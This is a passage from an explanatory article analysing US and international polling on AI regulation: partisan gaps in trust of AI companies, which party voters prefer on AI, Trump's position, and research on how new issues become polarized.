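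The figures on companies are more worrying for anyone who wants to keep AI out of party politics. The share of all adults with little or no confidence in the companies was 59% in both years, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, and the gap between them grew from 1 to 12 percentage points.

Republicans and Democrats have also moved further apart in how they rate some technology companies. According to Axios, OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a reputation ranking of America's most visible brands, was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X widened too. Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans.

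Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, even though the company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Perhaps a company can avoid a party label by keeping its distance from party leaders. But Anthropic may also be less well known than OpenAI, and people rarely have partisan feelings about a company they barely know.

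The surveys questioned different people each time, so some of these changes could come from people switching parties to match their views on AI. This is unlikely to explain most of the changes, because two years is a short time for so many people to switch parties over AI. The partisan gap also depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties had become equally concerned about AI's growing role in everyday life but still disagreed about regulation.

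Americans are more likely to trust independent experts than a new federal agency or AI companies to regulate AI. When Navigator let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to do it, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency, 21% AI companies, and 21% an international organization. This is encouraging for campaigns that rely on experts, as long as the experts don't work for AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of those companies.

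### Does either party own the issue?

Rasmussen concluded from its September survey that Democrats have a "significant advantage" on AI. A week later, AP-NORC found almost no difference, with 23% of adults trusting the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% trusting the Republican Party more.

The two organizations surveyed different people. Rasmussen polled 1,074 likely voters, who tend to have firmer party loyalties than adults in general. AP-NORC also let respondents say that neither party would do a good job, and 39% did. People with no real opinion of either party's AI policy can give that answer, but if a pollster only asks which party is better, they may name the party they usually prefer.

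Three other polls show how much the results vary. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) gives figures from April, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September, and *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is from late September.

| Poll | Democrats better | Republicans better | Everyone else | Democrats' share of those who chose |
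|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 51% | 46% | 3% | 53% |
| New York Times/Siena | 40% | 42% | 18% | 49% |
| Quinnipiac | 42% | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 23% | 21% | 56% | 52% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 13% of respondents volunteered "no difference," which wasn't offered as an answer. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI is also almost the same as their 12-point lead on who should control the House, according to Quinnipiac. Voters unhappy with Republicans in general may have preferred Democrats on AI without knowing what either party proposed. The same could be true of Rasmussen's voters.

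The New York Times/Siena poll doesn't fit the explanation that people were only expressing a general party preference. If they were, Democrats should have led on AI, as they did on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration. Instead, Democrats trailed on AI by 2 points, a gap within the margin of error.

The last column of the table is the best evidence that neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In three of the four polls, people who chose a party split almost evenly. Many people are also dissatisfied with both parties. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters reported by The Washington Times (2026), 33% considered both parties inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them.

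The Annenberg survey asked whether Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done better or worse than Trump on AI regulation and seven other issues. On AI regulation, 24% said "about the same", more than on any other issue. Matt Levendusky, who worked on the survey, said that "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do." AI was the least divisive issue, but the gap between the parties was still 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy. Naming two politicians is therefore already enough to produce a large split on AI.

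### Where party leaders stand

Trump has given voters the clearest cue. In September, Rothschild described Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and reported that Trump had raged online against "doomers". Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage.

Other Republicans have been more cautious, according to Rothschild, and Senator Josh Hawley has attacked AI outright. So Republican voters can find a prominent Republican on either side.

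Democrats are also divided. Rothschild says they talk about AI as an urgent issue but are "all over the map" about what to do. Both parties' positions change often, which makes it hard for voters to tell what either would do in office. A description from September may therefore soon be out of date.

Many Republicans don't seem to have absorbed Trump's position. *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked what they thought Trump's priority was and what their own was.

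| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is my priority | 80% | 73% |
| Safety is Trump's priority | 3% | 28% |
| Innovation is Trump's priority | 63% | 42% |
| Not sure about Trump's priority | 34% | 30% |

Among Republicans, 73% put safety first. Trump put innovation first in the view of 42%, and the other 58% thought he put safety first or weren't sure. So at least 15% of Republicans must have put safety first while thinking that Trump put innovation first. Only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and most of the rest had no opinion. By comparison, 77% approved of his performance as president.

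In experiments, voters usually move toward their leader's position when they learn it. Republican support for putting safety first could therefore fall if Trump's preference for speed became better known. Republicans might instead keep their view and think less of his policy, especially if they care about the issue. Trump could also move closer to their position. The poll can't show which outcome is most likely, and the parties' current agreement on safety has not yet been tested by a campaign in which every Republican voter knew Trump's position.

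Trump would have some reason to change his position on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was dealing with it. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and said that his administration and Congress weren't taking AI risks seriously enough.

### What could pull the parties apart?

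Leaders don't have to disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe to divide the public over it. They can also tie AI to something the parties already fight about. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how this happens in American state legislatures. They identify four possible triggers:

- How politicians define the problem. Calling AI a threat to civil rights may appeal to different legislators than calling it a contest with China.
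- Which remedy they propose. A new tax on robots is more likely to divide the parties than limited rules on product safety.
- Who speaks for it. Both parties may listen to academics, while civil rights groups or technology executives can put one side off.
- Which existing area of policy they attach it to. Criminal justice, for example, brings old party disputes with it.

Between 2019 and 2022, supporters of AI laws often won votes from both parties by choosing a policy area with few partisan disputes. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". They think it became harder as lobbyists organized and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

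The evidence comes from a survey of 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and from case studies in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, though they were fairly representative, with Republicans slightly overrepresented. The case studies covered only laws that passed. Bills that split the parties are more likely to fail, so this selection probably made cooperation look more common than it was. The laws also predate ChatGPT and dealt with particular uses of AI, not with catastrophe.

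Even so, the triggers fit the pattern in the AP-NORC poll. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats gave more weight to the environment, and the parties have long fought over all three. They gave about equal weight to keeping AI under human control, which isn't an old party dispute. A campaign to slow AI because data centers use too much energy could therefore lose Republicans who would have supported the same limits to keep AI under human control, though nobody has tested this directly.

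Job losses from AI could also divide the parties. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans worried that AI would take jobs in their household, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Yet similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that protecting workers should be a priority. They may disagree more when politicians propose ways to do it.

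A study by Borwein and colleagues suggests what that dispute could look like. They asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada what AI would do to things such as prices, product quality and jobs (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). Using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who give similar patterns of answers, they found four sets of beliefs.

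People in the most optimistic group expected AI to help workers do their jobs and make products cheaper and better. They favored policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. People who felt threatened expected that companies would replace workers and that consumers would suffer. They preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. These beliefs lined up with people's existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the divide.

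The survey can't show whether people's party shaped their beliefs about AI or the reverse, and it didn't cover catastrophic risk. But a rule that slows development of the most powerful AI systems could reduce that risk and might also delay job losses. If voters see such a rule mainly as protection for workers, people who favor retraining over restrictions may oppose it, even if they also fear losing control of AI.

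### Is this only an American problem?

Voters in other countries have also had to think about how to regulate AI, but without cues from Trump and the Democrats. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. Each proposal promoted either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could measure how much each one affected choices.

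Promoting safety instead of innovation had the largest effect, making people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. They picked roughly 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals. Government control and international rules each raised the chance of a proposal being chosen by only about 3 points. People in the United States had one of the strongest preferences for safety. The preference was weakest in China, where it could have been due to chance.

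People on the left and right did not differ in their support for regulation or in the kind they preferred. People who considered AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that opinions about AI regulation don't have to follow the usual political divide.

Competition between countries may matter more. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were the only countries where people didn't prefer international rules. Chinese participants preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents to the Fox News poll were split almost evenly on coordinating with other countries, with most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other. The lack of a clear American preference in the experiment may reflect a similar partisan split.

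The ideology result has a similar limitation because it combines all seven countries. Americans made up only a seventh of the sample, so a modest divide among them could go undetected. The proposals also had no party labels. An American conservative who chose the safer proposal in December 2025 might have chosen differently after reading that Trump opposed it.
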